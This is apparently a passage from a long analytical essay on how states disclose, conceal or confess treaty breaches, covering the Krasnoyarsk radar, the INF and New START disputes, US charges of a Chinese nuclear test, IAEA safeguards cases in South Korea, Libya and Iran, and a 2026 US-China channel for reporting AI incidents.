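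American law now requires an annual compliance report. The State Department's *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements* (2023) aims to give as much information as possible at an unclassified level. The State Department (2024) says its officials rely on evidence from the intelligence agencies and need the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence. The reports cover many treaties, including the chemical weapons treaty. They also assess American compliance, as in the first part of the State Department's 2025 report of the same title. But here the United States is judging itself, and it relies on review groups within the Defense Department to assess its armed forces.

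Readers outside government often cannot check the findings. The Federation of American Scientists' *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game* criticized an edition from Trump's first term for offering little evidence while his administration was leaving several agreements. Secrecy may have been necessary in some cases, but it makes it hard for readers to tell honest findings from convenient ones.

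### The Krasnoyarsk radar

An American satellite photographed the unfinished radar in July 1983, several years after construction began. The American commissioner on the SCC, General Richard Ellis, asked his counterpart, Viktor Starodubov, to stop the work. Starodubov called the charge groundless and said the radar would track spacecraft. Ellis replied that it faced the wrong way to follow launches and landings, resembled known Soviet early-warning radars, and filled an obvious gap in their coverage. *Siberian radar facility called most serious ABM violation* (Gertz, 1985) quotes at length from the leaked secret American report that revealed this confidential exchange.

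Private dialogue was hardly tried on its own. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* was already describing the satellite photographs and complaining about the administration's silence on 5 August 1983. The government's 1984 report called the radar "almost certainly" a violation, and its February 1985 report dropped the qualifier. Reagan also raised American concerns about compliance directly with Gorbachev at their meetings in 1985 and 1986. In the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, Reagan complained that the Soviet Union had corrected nothing despite the reports to Congress and the talks in the SCC.

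Soviet officials privately knew that the Americans were right about the treaty. Katayev (1986), who worked on defence for the Communist Party's Central Committee, wrote that December that the radar contradicted the treaty because it faced inward. The Soviet military had chosen the site mainly to save money. A legal site in the far north would have meant building in terrible weather with no roads or railways nearby, according to a Soviet account that the American arms control expert Michael Krepon summarizes in *Krasnoyarsk* (Arms Control Wonk, 2019).

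In a secret paper of June 1986, the CIA also concluded, correctly, that the radar was an early-warning station and that transport and cost explained its location (Hoffman, 2010, *The Glasnost tours*). American officials nevertheless kept warning in public that it could direct a nationwide missile defence. The radar's location broke the treaty whatever its purpose, so they could have made the accusation without this more alarming claim. The government declassified the CIA paper only in 2000.

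In September 1987 the Soviet Union let members of Congress and journalists visit the radar site, where they took more than 1,000 photographs. The visitors said afterwards that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*. Soviet leaders gained some favourable publicity without admitting anything. The visit shows that openness can mislead if visitors see only an unfinished building.

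Two months later six senior Soviet officials, including Foreign Minister Shevardnadze, signed a memo about how to use the Krasnoyarsk radar in bargaining. The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty* shows that they wanted the United States to halt work on its radar at Fylingdales in England and discuss another at Thule in Greenland. Moscow said both broke the treaty because they stood outside American territory, while Washington said it was only modernizing older radars there. As a last resort, the officials would offer to dismantle the equipment at Krasnoyarsk if both countries promised not to leave the treaty for ten years. Moscow made a similar offer in public in July 1988.

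The United States rejected any trade. At a review of the treaty that August, it said that new nuclear agreements would be impossible until the Soviet Union dismantled the radar, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*. It also threatened to call the radar a material breach, which would have given the United States legal grounds to leave the treaty. An ambassador told the newspaper in *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* that each side by then cared about "face". Publicity had made it more embarrassing for Soviet leaders to give way.

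The two sides used private talks to look for a way out. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, a Soviet official said during the review that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed destroying the radar, and informally suggested that the two countries run it together to track objects in space. American officials refused, but the State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* shows that they considered a joint statement on the ABM Treaty that would have let Moscow dismantle the radar and use parts of the site for something else.

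Shevardnadze finally made the admission in private, at a meeting in Wyoming in September 1989. He told Baker, the US secretary of state, that the Soviet Union had chosen the site of its early-warning radar for convenience and would dismantle the radar. A month later he told the Soviet parliament that the station, "as big as an Egyptian pyramid", had openly violated the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Switch Stance, Admit Treaty Violation* (1989). He said the leadership had needed time to learn the whole truth. Hoffman doubts this because Shevardnadze had signed the bargaining memo two years earlier.

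Asia Times attributes the admission to sustained American pressure. The refusal to conclude new agreements probably mattered most, because Gorbachev wanted a treaty to cut strategic weapons and the radar was blocking it. Publicity made it harder for American officials to drop the matter. The Soviet explanation also failed to convince prominent American supporters of arms control, including Robert McNamara and George Kennan, whom Moscow could not easily dismiss as hostile. But Shevardnadze condemned the invasion of Afghanistan in the same speech, so the confession was also part of a wider break with past Soviet policy. The radar had never worked, so the military lost much less by giving it up than it would have by giving up a weapon in service.

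### The INF Treaty and the 9M729 missile

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. In 2013 the Obama administration told Russia privately that it suspected a breach. Russia denied having any missile that the treaty banned. The accusation reached the press in January 2014, and that July the State Department publicly concluded in its compliance report that Russia had tested a banned cruise missile. The report did not include the missile's name or the dates and locations of the tests.

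American officials later said they had given Russia much more detail in private, including the locations of tests and the names of companies that had worked on the missile. Russia answered that the information was too vague to identify the weapon. The two countries discussed the dispute in the treaty's private commission in 2016 and 2017 but did not resolve it. In late 2017 the United States publicly used the missile's Russian designation, 9M729. Russia then acknowledged that the missile existed, but claimed it could not fly as far as 500 kilometres.

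Russia thus changed its account of the missile but had still begun to deploy it by early 2017, more than two years after the first public accusation. Private dialogue had not produced an admission either, though it had lasted only about a year before the report appeared. Krepon suspects that the Russian military wanted to recover missiles that Gorbachev had given up. He calls this speculative, but if he is right, neither procedure offered Russia enough in return for destroying a weapon it wanted. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, R was high because confessing meant losing the missile, while D was mostly criticism and modest sanctions.

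In November 2018, Dan Coats, the US Director of National Intelligence, explained the American evidence more fully. He said that Russia had tested the 9M729 from a fixed launcher to well over 500 kilometres, and from a mobile launcher to less than 500 kilometres. The treaty allowed long-range tests from a fixed launcher if the missile was meant for ships or aircraft. By combining the two sets of tests, Russia could develop a long-range missile for a mobile launcher while each test looked legal. Coats did not publish the tracking data, presumably to avoid helping Russia learn how the United States observed the tests.

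In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's canister and launcher near Moscow and said that the missile had a range of 480 kilometres. The United States and most of its allies stayed away. They missed little evidence, because a missile's range can't be verified from a static display, but their absence gave Russia a chance to say that they were not interested in the facts.

Russia also accused the United States of breaking the treaty. It said that American Mk-41 launchers at a missile-defence base in Romania could fire Tomahawk cruise missiles, that target missiles used in missile-defence tests had forbidden ranges, and that armed drones fitted the treaty's definition of a cruise missile. The United States replied that the Romanian launchers lacked the equipment to fire Tomahawks, that the treaty allowed such targets, and that drones, unlike cruise missiles, return to base. The complaint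 about the launchers was the most serious. In August 2019, just over two weeks after the treaty ended, the United States fired a ground-launched cruise missile from an Mk-41. American officials said that this launcher differed from those in Romania, but Russia could hardly verify this from outside.

Each side could have let the other inspect the equipment in dispute. In October 2020, when the treaty no longer bound either side, President Putin proposed mutual checks of the American launchers in Europe and of Russian bases in Kaliningrad, where he said there were no 9M729 missiles. Such visits could have reduced some fears, but confirming that a base in Kaliningrad had no 9M729 missiles would not have revealed the missile's range.

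Publicity had more effect on American allies. Some European governments had been cautious, but in late 2018 the Netherlands said it could confirm the breach from its own sources, and in December NATO's foreign ministers jointly declared Russia in violation. President Trump had announced in October that he would leave the treaty, so the allies' support helped him blame Russia but did not save the agreement. The United States suspended its obligations in February 2019, Russia did the same, and the treaty ended on 2 August. Krepon notes that Russia could also put some of the blame on the United States, because Trump began the withdrawal.

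### New START and the end of inspections

New START, in force from 2011, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, because satellites can count missiles but not the warheads inside them. The two countries also exchanged data and discussed problems in a confidential commission, much as they had in the SCC. Russia complained for years that the United States had not converted some submarine launchers and bombers in a way that Russia could verify, but both sides continued to inspect and share data during the dispute.

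The United States and Russia stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia closed its sites to inspectors. It said that sanctions and travel restrictions over its invasion of Ukraine kept its own inspectors from visiting the United States on equal terms. American officials denied this. Russia then called off that November's commission meeting, closing the private channel for resolving the dispute.

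On 31 January 2023 the State Department told Congress that Russia was not complying with New START, because it had refused inspections and had not rescheduled a meeting of the treaty's commission. The Senate had required an annual report on the treaty by that date, so the timing does not show that officials chose that moment to shame Russia. They didn't need secret evidence, since Russia had refused the inspections openly. The department also thought Russia might have slightly exceeded the treaty's warhead limit at times in 2022, but it was less certain of this and did not accuse Russia of breaching the limit.

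Three weeks later Putin suspended Russia's participation. The public finding may have made this easier to justify, but it was probably not the main cause. Russia had been refusing inspections since August, and Putin blamed Western support for Ukraine and Ukrainian attacks on bomber bases. Russia said it would keep to the treaty's limits. The United States responded by withholding its own data to bring Russia back into participation, but this left both countries knowing less about each other's forces. In a later report, summarized in Defence Blog's *Russia violates nuclear pact terms*, the United States again objected to the lack of inspections and data.

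An admission would have solved nothing here, because Russia did not dispute what it had done. It was using the inspections as leverage in a much larger conflict, and neither a private offer of help nor public criticism could change that. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had proposed that both sides keep to its limits for another year, but Christopher Yeaw, an American official, said he knew of no such agreement, according to the Libertarian Institute's *US Official Says No 'Gentlemen's Agreement' with Russia* (2026).

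### The charge that China tested a nuclear weapon

The day after New START expired, US under secretary of state Thomas DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament that China had secretly carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. Hansler and Atwood (2026), in *US accuses China of secret nuclear test*, report that he also accused China of preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons. DiNanno said China had hidden its activity by "decoupling", or setting off a device in a large cavern to weaken the seismic waves. Earlier compliance reports had accused Russia of small nuclear tests, and the 2020 edition had raised concerns about China, but DiNanno gave a specific date for the alleged Chinese test.

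China and the United States have signed but not ratified the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, and it is not in force, so nobody can use its procedure for on-site inspections. The treaty's organization runs a worldwide monitoring network, and its head, Robert Floyd, said the network had detected nothing that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test. The network can reliably detect explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more.

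Later that month, Yeaw said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 explosion at Lop Nor, China's test site, and that the signal fitted neither mining nor an earthquake. According to National Herald's *US official alleges covert Chinese nuclear test in 2020*, Floyd replied that the station had recorded two small events 12 seconds apart, and that scientists could not confidently determine their cause from these data alone.

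A rough calculation shows why. For an explosion in hard rock, seismologists often relate magnitude (m) to yield in thousands of tonnes of TNT (Y) by

m = 4.45 + 0.75 log₁₀ Y.

A magnitude of 2.75 corresponds to a yield of about 5 tonnes, which an ordinary chemical explosion could produce. In ideal conditions, a large cavern can make an explosion look about seventy times smaller, so the same signal could come from a nuclear test of nearly 400 tonnes, within the range DiNanno described. The formula is less reliable for such small events, and few caverns would muffle an explosion that much, but a single measurement can't rule out either a chemical explosion or a nuclear test.

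Yeaw said that his assessment also rested on other data, which the government has not published in full. If the data came from a spy or a secret sensor, publishing them could help China hide later tests. But China denied the charge and accused the United States of seeking an excuse to resume its own testing, which Trump had called for in 2025. The administration also wanted China to join a new treaty limiting nuclear weapons. The charge may still be true, but governments that don't already trust the United States have little reason to accept it without evidence they can examine.

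The United States had also been discussing China's growing arsenal privately with Chinese officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in September 2026 by Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026). *Trump-Xi Jinping, the nuclear dossier emerges* (Williams, 2026) reports that at meetings in Geneva, New York and Casablanca, American officials asked them to respond to the testing allegations. The Journal's report appeared as Trump received President Xi at the White House. Chinese officials had already denied the test in public, so admitting it in these talks would have meant contradicting themselves, with some risk that the admission would leak.

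On 30 September the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its ability to detect small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick's *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (2026) links the experiment to the technique DiNanno accused China of using. If the United States shares the measurements, scientists in other countries could use them to judge the 2020 signals for themselves.

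## Nuclear safeguards: confession, concealment and referral

The United States published its suspicions about Russian missiles and Chinese nuclear tests. But it has also helped to hide other countries' secret nuclear weapons programmes, although it was a leading supporter of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). States without nuclear weapons that join the NPT promise not to acquire them. They also conclude a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which they declare their uranium and plutonium and let inspectors check it. Carnegie and Carson (2018), in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, explain the American silence by arguing that exposing one breach can encourage others.

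### How news of a breach can spread it

They describe two ways this can happen. In the pessimism mechanism, governments learn that others break the rule more often than they thought, and conclude that breaking it would do their own reputations little harm. The idea comes from sociologists who noticed that people obey some norms partly because they overestimate how many others do. In the threat mechanism, a government learns that a neighbour or an enemy is acquiring a weapon, and arms itself in response. The threat mechanism applies only when a breach endangers other states, which breaking an AI treaty might do but violating human rights seldom does.

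Carnegie and Carson model their argument as a game between three states. The violator, A, decides whether to build a weapon in secret. The enforcer, E, sees what A has done, but the onlooker, B, does not. If A has broken the rule, E either publishes its evidence or hides it. If E publishes, A can give up the weapon and escape punishment, or keep it and be punished. B then decides whether to build a weapon too. E wants as many states as possible to comply, and is slightly worse off if it hides a breach. Chance determines how much A wants the weapon and how hard E can punish it.

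B's choice depends on three quantities. Let b be B's net benefit from having the weapon, d the extra security it gives B if A is also armed, and Ω the value B places on each state that complies, including itself. B will stay unarmed if it knows that A has no weapon, and arm if it knows that A has one, when

b < Ω < b + d.

Suppose Ω is 5, b is 3 and d is 4. Staying unarmed leaves B 2 units better off if A has no weapon and 2 units worse off if A has one. B therefore stays unarmed as long as it thinks the chance that A has a weapon is below 50 percent. If B puts that chance at 25 percent, it will do nothing, but it may start its own programme once E confirms the suspicion.

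E does best to publish the breach if A will give way under pressure, because B can then see that the danger has gone. Publishing is also best if A won't give way but B wouldn't follow its example, since hiding a breach is burdensome and someone may later expose the cover-up. E does best to hide the breach only when A will keep the weapon and B would respond by building one.

Carnegie and Carson's game covers only half of their argument. They assume that each state's compliance is worth the same to B however many others comply, so B arms because of the threat, and learning that breaches are common has no separate effect. For the pessimism mechanism, they rely on the sociological research and on what American officials wrote.

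### What American officials hid

Carnegie and Carson applied the argument to 13 secret programmes. They left out Iran because the case was still open, Yugoslavia because key documents remained classified, and Syria because the United States knew no more than other governments did. They used declassified American papers to judge whether officials expected each violator to give way. They rated the risk that others would follow as high if officials expected more than one other state to acquire nuclear weapons in response, or if the case fell in the NPT's first decade, when the rule was most fragile. The table shows what the theory predicts for each combination and the cases that fit it.

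| | Violator likely to give way | Violator unlikely to give way |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others follow | Publicize: Algeria, Libya | Publicize: Argentina, Brazil |
| High risk that others follow | Publicize: Iraq after 1990, North Korea, South Korea, Taiwan | Hide: India, Iraq before 1990, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa |

The two researchers coded the United States as doing what the theory predicts in all 13 cases. This perfect match calls for some caution, because the same two people judged both what officials expected and whether those officials had hidden the programme.

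The documents on Israel are the most persuasive. By 1969 American officials had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon and would not give it up under any pressure. They feared that Arab states would seek their own or ask for Soviet nuclear protection, and that countries elsewhere would be less willing to sign the NPT. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that summer that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". In September Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep Israel's status secret. *The New York Times* reported the following year that Israel was believed to have the bomb. American officials had expected leaks, but hoped that without confirmation other countries might hold back for at least five to ten years.

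These papers show what officials believed, but the officials may have been wrong. Egypt's president had publicly warned of a future Israeli bomb as early as 1960, and we don't know whether an American announcement would have pushed Egypt into building its own.

In Brazil's case, publicity neither stopped the breach nor spread it to other states. American officials did not expect Brazil to give way, but they made no effort to hide its nuclear programme because they thought its rivalry with Argentina was mild. American pressure angered both countries so much that they began to cooperate on nuclear technology. They were already holding talks that reassured each about the other's intentions, and Brazil dismantled its programme in 1990.

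"Publicity" in this study includes not only public naming but also private warnings to another government and leaks that officials had authorized. When the United States discovered South Korea's weapons programme in 1975, it quietly approached the countries that might supply equipment and briefed journalists anonymously. It also threatened to withhold loans for South Korea's nuclear industry and $225 million a year in military aid. South Korea suspended the programme in December 1976. The threats probably mattered more than the newspaper articles, so the case is not good evidence that open accusation works.

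Most of the hidden programmes also did not breach the treaty, because only one of the five states, Iraq, belonged to the NPT at the time. Carnegie and Carson include the others because governments treated the ban on new nuclear arsenals as universal. American officials did worry about how those programmes would affect the NPT. Still, a treaty body that discovers a breach by a member may have a legal duty to act on it.

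A simpler explanation is that the United States protected its friends. Carnegie and Carson reply that it hid the programmes of India and Iraq, which were not allies, and that its relations with Pakistan and South Africa changed over the years. It also acted against two close partners, South Korea and Taiwan. They concede that alliance partly explains the case of Pakistan. But the United States was helping Iraq in its war against Iran during the 1980s, so the lack of a formal alliance doesn't rule out that it was protecting a friend.

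### What hiding breaches costs, and what confidentiality adds

An enforcer that sometimes hides breaches also makes its silence less reassuring. In the game, E's silence can mean that A has no weapon, or that A has one and E can't make it give the weapon up. Let p be the chance that A wants the weapon too little to build it, and q the chance that E could force a determined A to give way. When E says nothing, B should put the chance of a hidden weapon at

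(1 − p)(1 − q) / [p + (1 − p)(1 − q)].

If p is 0.6 and q is 0.5, this comes to 25 percent, and the onlooker in the earlier example stays unarmed. If p falls to 0.3, the figure rises to 54 percent, and B arms although it has seen no evidence and A may have done nothing. An enforcer that always published would avoid this, because its silence would mean that A was complying. But it could not keep a promise to always publish once it found a breach that was dangerous to reveal.

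Carnegie and Carson suggest that an international body would find it harder to conceal a breach, because many governments take part in its work. For decades the IAEA mostly checked the sites that states chose to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found how far Iraq's secret nuclear programme had advanced, and governments then gave the IAEA more power. Carnegie and Carson think it plausible that governments did so partly because the United States had been hiding other states' secret programmes.

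Inspectors could make little use of their new powers unless someone told them where to look. Carnegie and Carson (2020), in *Secrets in Global Governance*, argue that governments often withhold evidence of breaches because releasing it would reveal commercial secrets or how they collected it. An international body that can keep such evidence confidential will receive more of it. *Briefly Noted* (2021), a review of the book in *Ethics & International Affairs*, gives an example of the danger of disclosure. After Germany released surveillance photographs that showed mass graves in Bosnia, Bosnian Serbs destroyed graves. The book draws on data about how 106 organizations handle sensitive information. One of its cases is the IAEA, which began to accept intelligence from its members in the early 1990s and used American information to insist on visiting more sites in Iran.

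This is good evidence that confidentiality helps accusers, but it does not show that confidentiality helps a state to confess. Confidentiality also gives influence to whoever has the most intelligence to share. According to *Briefly Noted*, the United States shares more than anyone else, so the IAEA has looked harder at Iran than at American allies such as Pakistan. The comparison is not quite fair, because Pakistan never joined the NPT and so gave inspectors far fewer rights.

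The IAEA must also protect what inspectors learn from the state itself. Safeguards agreements bar it from publishing this information but let it give its 35-country Board of Governors what the Board needs to judge a case. In practice, the rules protect the design of a plant much better than they hide the existence of a dispute. The IAEA marked its 2004 report on South Korea "for official use only" and released it two weeks later, when the Board had finished with it. Its report on Iran of 13 November 2026 was also confidential, but news agencies described it the same day.

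### South Korea's partial confession

IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) shows that inspectors forced part of South Korea's 2004 disclosure of several secret experiments, which people often cite as an example of a state coming forward. In November 1997 inspectors found two particles containing plutonium in samples from a research reactor site in Seoul. The sampling method was new, so they treated the result with caution. When the IAEA raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea did not acknowledge any work on separating plutonium. More samples confirmed the finding in October 2003, and the IAEA asked again. In March 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had carried out a plutonium separation experiment in 1982.

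South Korea's admission about uranium was more voluntary. The IAEA asked to visit a laser laboratory in Daejeon in December 2002 and April 2003, and South Korea refused both times. Its Additional Protocol, which required it to declare more of its nuclear research and open more places to inspectors, took effect in February 2004. In March South Korea let inspectors into the laboratory but did not let them take samples, and it still maintained that the laser work had involved no nuclear material. On 23 August, in its first declaration under the protocol, it admitted that scientists there had enriched uranium in 2000, raising the share of the isotope uranium-235 to an average of 10 percent and a maximum of 77 percent. Natural uranium contains less than 1 percent uranium-235, and the uranium in a typical bomb contains about 90 percent.

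As with Israel's refrigerants, the admission came with a declaration that was due anyway. Inspectors already suspected the laboratory and would soon be able to take samples there, so the probability of detection, in Kaplow and Shavell's terms, had risen sharply. The government may also have learned of the matter only shortly before. Nautilus Institute's *South Korea’s Nuclear Mis-Adventures* reports that the research institute told its own ministry only in late June 2004, apparently because it had expected to keep such a small amount hidden. If so, the scientists had concealed the matter for four years, and the ministry reported it about two months after being told.

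Even then the declaration was incomplete. Inspectors found further undeclared work on turning uranium into metal, and South Korea described an enrichment experiment from 1979–1981 only after published information led the IAEA to ask about it.

The scientists had made only 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, while the IAEA's yardstick for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. That November, the IAEA's Board called the failure to report the experiments a "serious concern", but noted the small amounts, found no sign that the work had continued, and welcomed South Korea's cooperation (IAEA, 2004). It did not make a finding of non-compliance, which the IAEA's statute would have obliged it to report to the UN Security Council, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026).

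### Libya's secret talks

Libya had much more to confess. In March 2003 its envoys approached British officials, and secret talks with Britain and the United States went on for the rest of the year. In October the two governments arranged for a ship bound for Libya to be diverted and searched. It was carrying parts for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, and Libya could hardly deny after this that it was buying them. On 19 December the Libyan leader, Muammar Gaddafi, publicly gave up his nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and American and British experts removed the most sensitive equipment within months.

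The Board found Libya in non-compliance in March 2004. But it praised Libya's cooperation and reported the case to the Security Council for information only, without requesting penalties. The United States then lifted most of its sanctions.

Private talks probably made it easier for Gaddafi to confess, because he could find out what he would gain before he admitted anything in public. He was also under pressure from years of sanctions, the American invasion of Iraq in the month the talks began, and the seizure of the ship, which proved that foreign intelligence services had found his suppliers. His confession was incomplete. After rebels overthrew him in 2011 with the help of NATO airstrikes, the new government reported chemical weapons that he had never declared. His fall may have made other leaders less willing to accept such a bargain.

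### Iran from exposure to referral

Iran hid its nuclear programme for almost two decades, according to VOA's *IAEA Considers Action on Countries' Failure to Report Nuclear Activities* (2004), before an exiled opposition group publicly described two secret sites in August 2002, including a large enrichment plant at Natanz. The exposure brought inspectors into the plant and led Iran to suspend enrichment for a time while it negotiated with Britain, France and Germany. The talks failed and Iran resumed the work. The Board found it in non-compliance in 2005 and referred it to the Security Council in 2006. Iran kept enriching uranium despite the sanctions that followed. In 2015 it accepted limits in return for sanctions relief, but the United States left that agreement in 2018.

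The next dispute concerned older activities. From 2019 the IAEA asked Iran to explain uranium particles at places it had never declared. The Board passed five resolutions calling for cooperation between June 2020 and November 2024. On 12 June 2025 it again found Iran in non-compliance, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva's *Atomic watchdog says Iran not complying nuclear safeguards* (2025). The resolution, IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), refers to a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had since cleaned up some of the places and given explanations that the IAEA did not find credible. The Board put off reporting the non-compliance to the Security Council.

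Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan that same day. Inspectors were due there on 13 June, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), but Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the bombing on 22 June.

The Board's finding is unlikely to have set off the attacks by itself. When UN Geneva reported the vote, it already mentioned an expected Israeli attack, and an operation of that size takes much longer than a day to prepare. The finding may have made the attacks easier to justify, but the dates don't show that Israel would otherwise have held back.

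The attacks on Iran, not just the finding, helped end the inspections. The IAEA's November 2026 report, in a Persian text published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, records that the IAEA stopped its checks when the attacks began and withdrew all its inspectors at the end of June for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) reports that the law cited safety concerns and the IAEA's failure to condemn the attacks. Iran's mission in Vienna adds, in a note published by Mehr News, that the safeguards agreement contains no rules for wartime. The IAEA answers that no state may suspend the agreement. The attacks could explain why Iran closed its bombed sites, but not why it had failed to account for the uranium particles in the six years before.

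A later resolution is more clearly connected to the loss of access. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on a procedure for resuming inspections. On 20 November the Board passed a resolution demanding information about Iran's enriched uranium, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, writes that the resolution prompted the cancellation, and Iran says the same. It is less clear how much access the IAEA lost, because inspectors had not returned to the bombed enrichment plants under the agreement.

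The Board waited 15 months before reporting Iran to the Security Council. Britain and the other sponsors of the referral said the Board had delayed to give Iran time to change course. On 10 June 2026 the Board recorded in a resolution, IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), that Iran had still not remedied the breach. It referred Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. By then the United States and Iran had been at war again since February.

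Iran had little reason to fear the referral. The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* notes that Russia and China, which voted against the resolution, can veto any action by the Security Council. But candour could be dangerous. Before the 2025 attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. A full declaration would have to give the location of whatever survived. While American aircraft are still bombing Iran, its leaders may fear that anything they tell inspectors will reach the people choosing targets.

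Inspectors visited the Bushehr power plant in September 2026 but had seen none of the damaged sites by mid-November. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that the IAEA could not rule out that Iran had diverted nuclear material to other uses, which is not evidence that it had. The IAEA's head, Rafael Grossi, proposed that inspectors return gradually. An Iranian deputy foreign minister said on 15 November that inspectors would not enter the damaged sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

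### Whether leniency rewarded candour or alliance

The Board dealt with South Korea, Libya and Iran within about two years of one another, so comparing the three cases at least holds the period roughly constant.

| State | How the breach came to light | Scale | The Board's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Inspectors' samples and its own declaration | Milligrams of enriched uranium | Expressed concern, made no finding of non-compliance |
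| Libya | Secret talks, then a public announcement | Imported centrifuges and a bomb design | Found non-compliance, praised cooperation, reported for information |
| Iran | Disclosure by an exiled opposition group | A large enrichment plant under construction | Found non-compliance in 2005, referred it in 2006 |

Libya is the best evidence that states benefit from candour, because it escaped penalties for a serious weapons programme despite being a long-standing adversary of the United States. But the Board still found Libya in non-compliance, although Libya cooperated at least as fully as South Korea. Candour alone therefore can't explain why South Korea avoided such a finding, but the tiny scale of its experiments or its alliance with the United States could.

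Critics at the time thought that alliance was the reason. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) objects that the IAEA's report confirmed enrichment of up to 77 percent without examining whether the work had a military purpose. The report also repeated without comment South Korea's claim that scientists had acted without the government's knowledge. Both points were reasonable to raise about a country that had once had a weapons programme, had denied the plutonium work and had twice kept inspectors out of a laboratory. But the institute stopped at 200 milligrams, and it would have made more if it had wanted material for a bomb.

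Iran also received some leniency after its exposure. The Board knew by late 2003 that Iran had hidden enrichment and plutonium experiments for many years, but it delayed a formal finding until 2005 while European governments negotiated. It delayed again in 2025 and 2026. In both periods, the Board seems to have used the threat of referral as a bargaining tool and to have referred Iran only when talks had failed.

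A better test would compare states whose breaches were similar in size. If an American adversary promptly reported a few milligrams of enriched uranium and the Board treated it as it had treated South Korea, candour would look like the better explanation. If an American ally hid a plant as large as Natanz and still avoided a finding, that would suggest alliance mattered more. Neither has happened under the NPT. Until one does, a government on bad terms with the United States has some reason to doubt that confessing would get it the same treatment as South Korea, which makes it less likely to confess.

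## The US–China channel for AI incidents

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on regular talks about AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. No treaty limits the AI systems they may build, and no body like the IAEA inspects their laboratories. The channel is the closest they have come to a procedure for self-reporting, although neither would be admitting a breach by using it.

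### What the two governments agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes these as the first such talks under the Trump administration. American officials announced plans for an incident line just before the presidents' September meeting in Washington, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026). The White House published its summary of the meeting's results on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both.

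| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| What the channel covers | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

The passages otherwise match almost word for word. The difference over the date hardly matters, but the one over the name might. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use his term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* If the term is a new name for AI, the two texts cover the same incidents. But an official who took "super intelligence" literally could argue that an accident with an older or weaker model didn't count. As Downs noted of other treaties, a government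 can later use a vague clause as an excuse.

The governments also seem to want different things from the arrangement. Trump wrote before the summit that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is", while Xi stressed keeping it under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Sputnik's Chinese-language service reports that on 28 September a journalist suggested to the Chinese foreign ministry that a warning mechanism suited the American preference for narrow cooperation on safety better than China's preference for broad international rules. The ministry's spokesman answered that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Beijing may therefore regard the incident channel as a minor addition to the wider agreements it wants.

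### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the US and China had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The talks were meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". They involve no commitment to slow AI development (*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China*, 2026).

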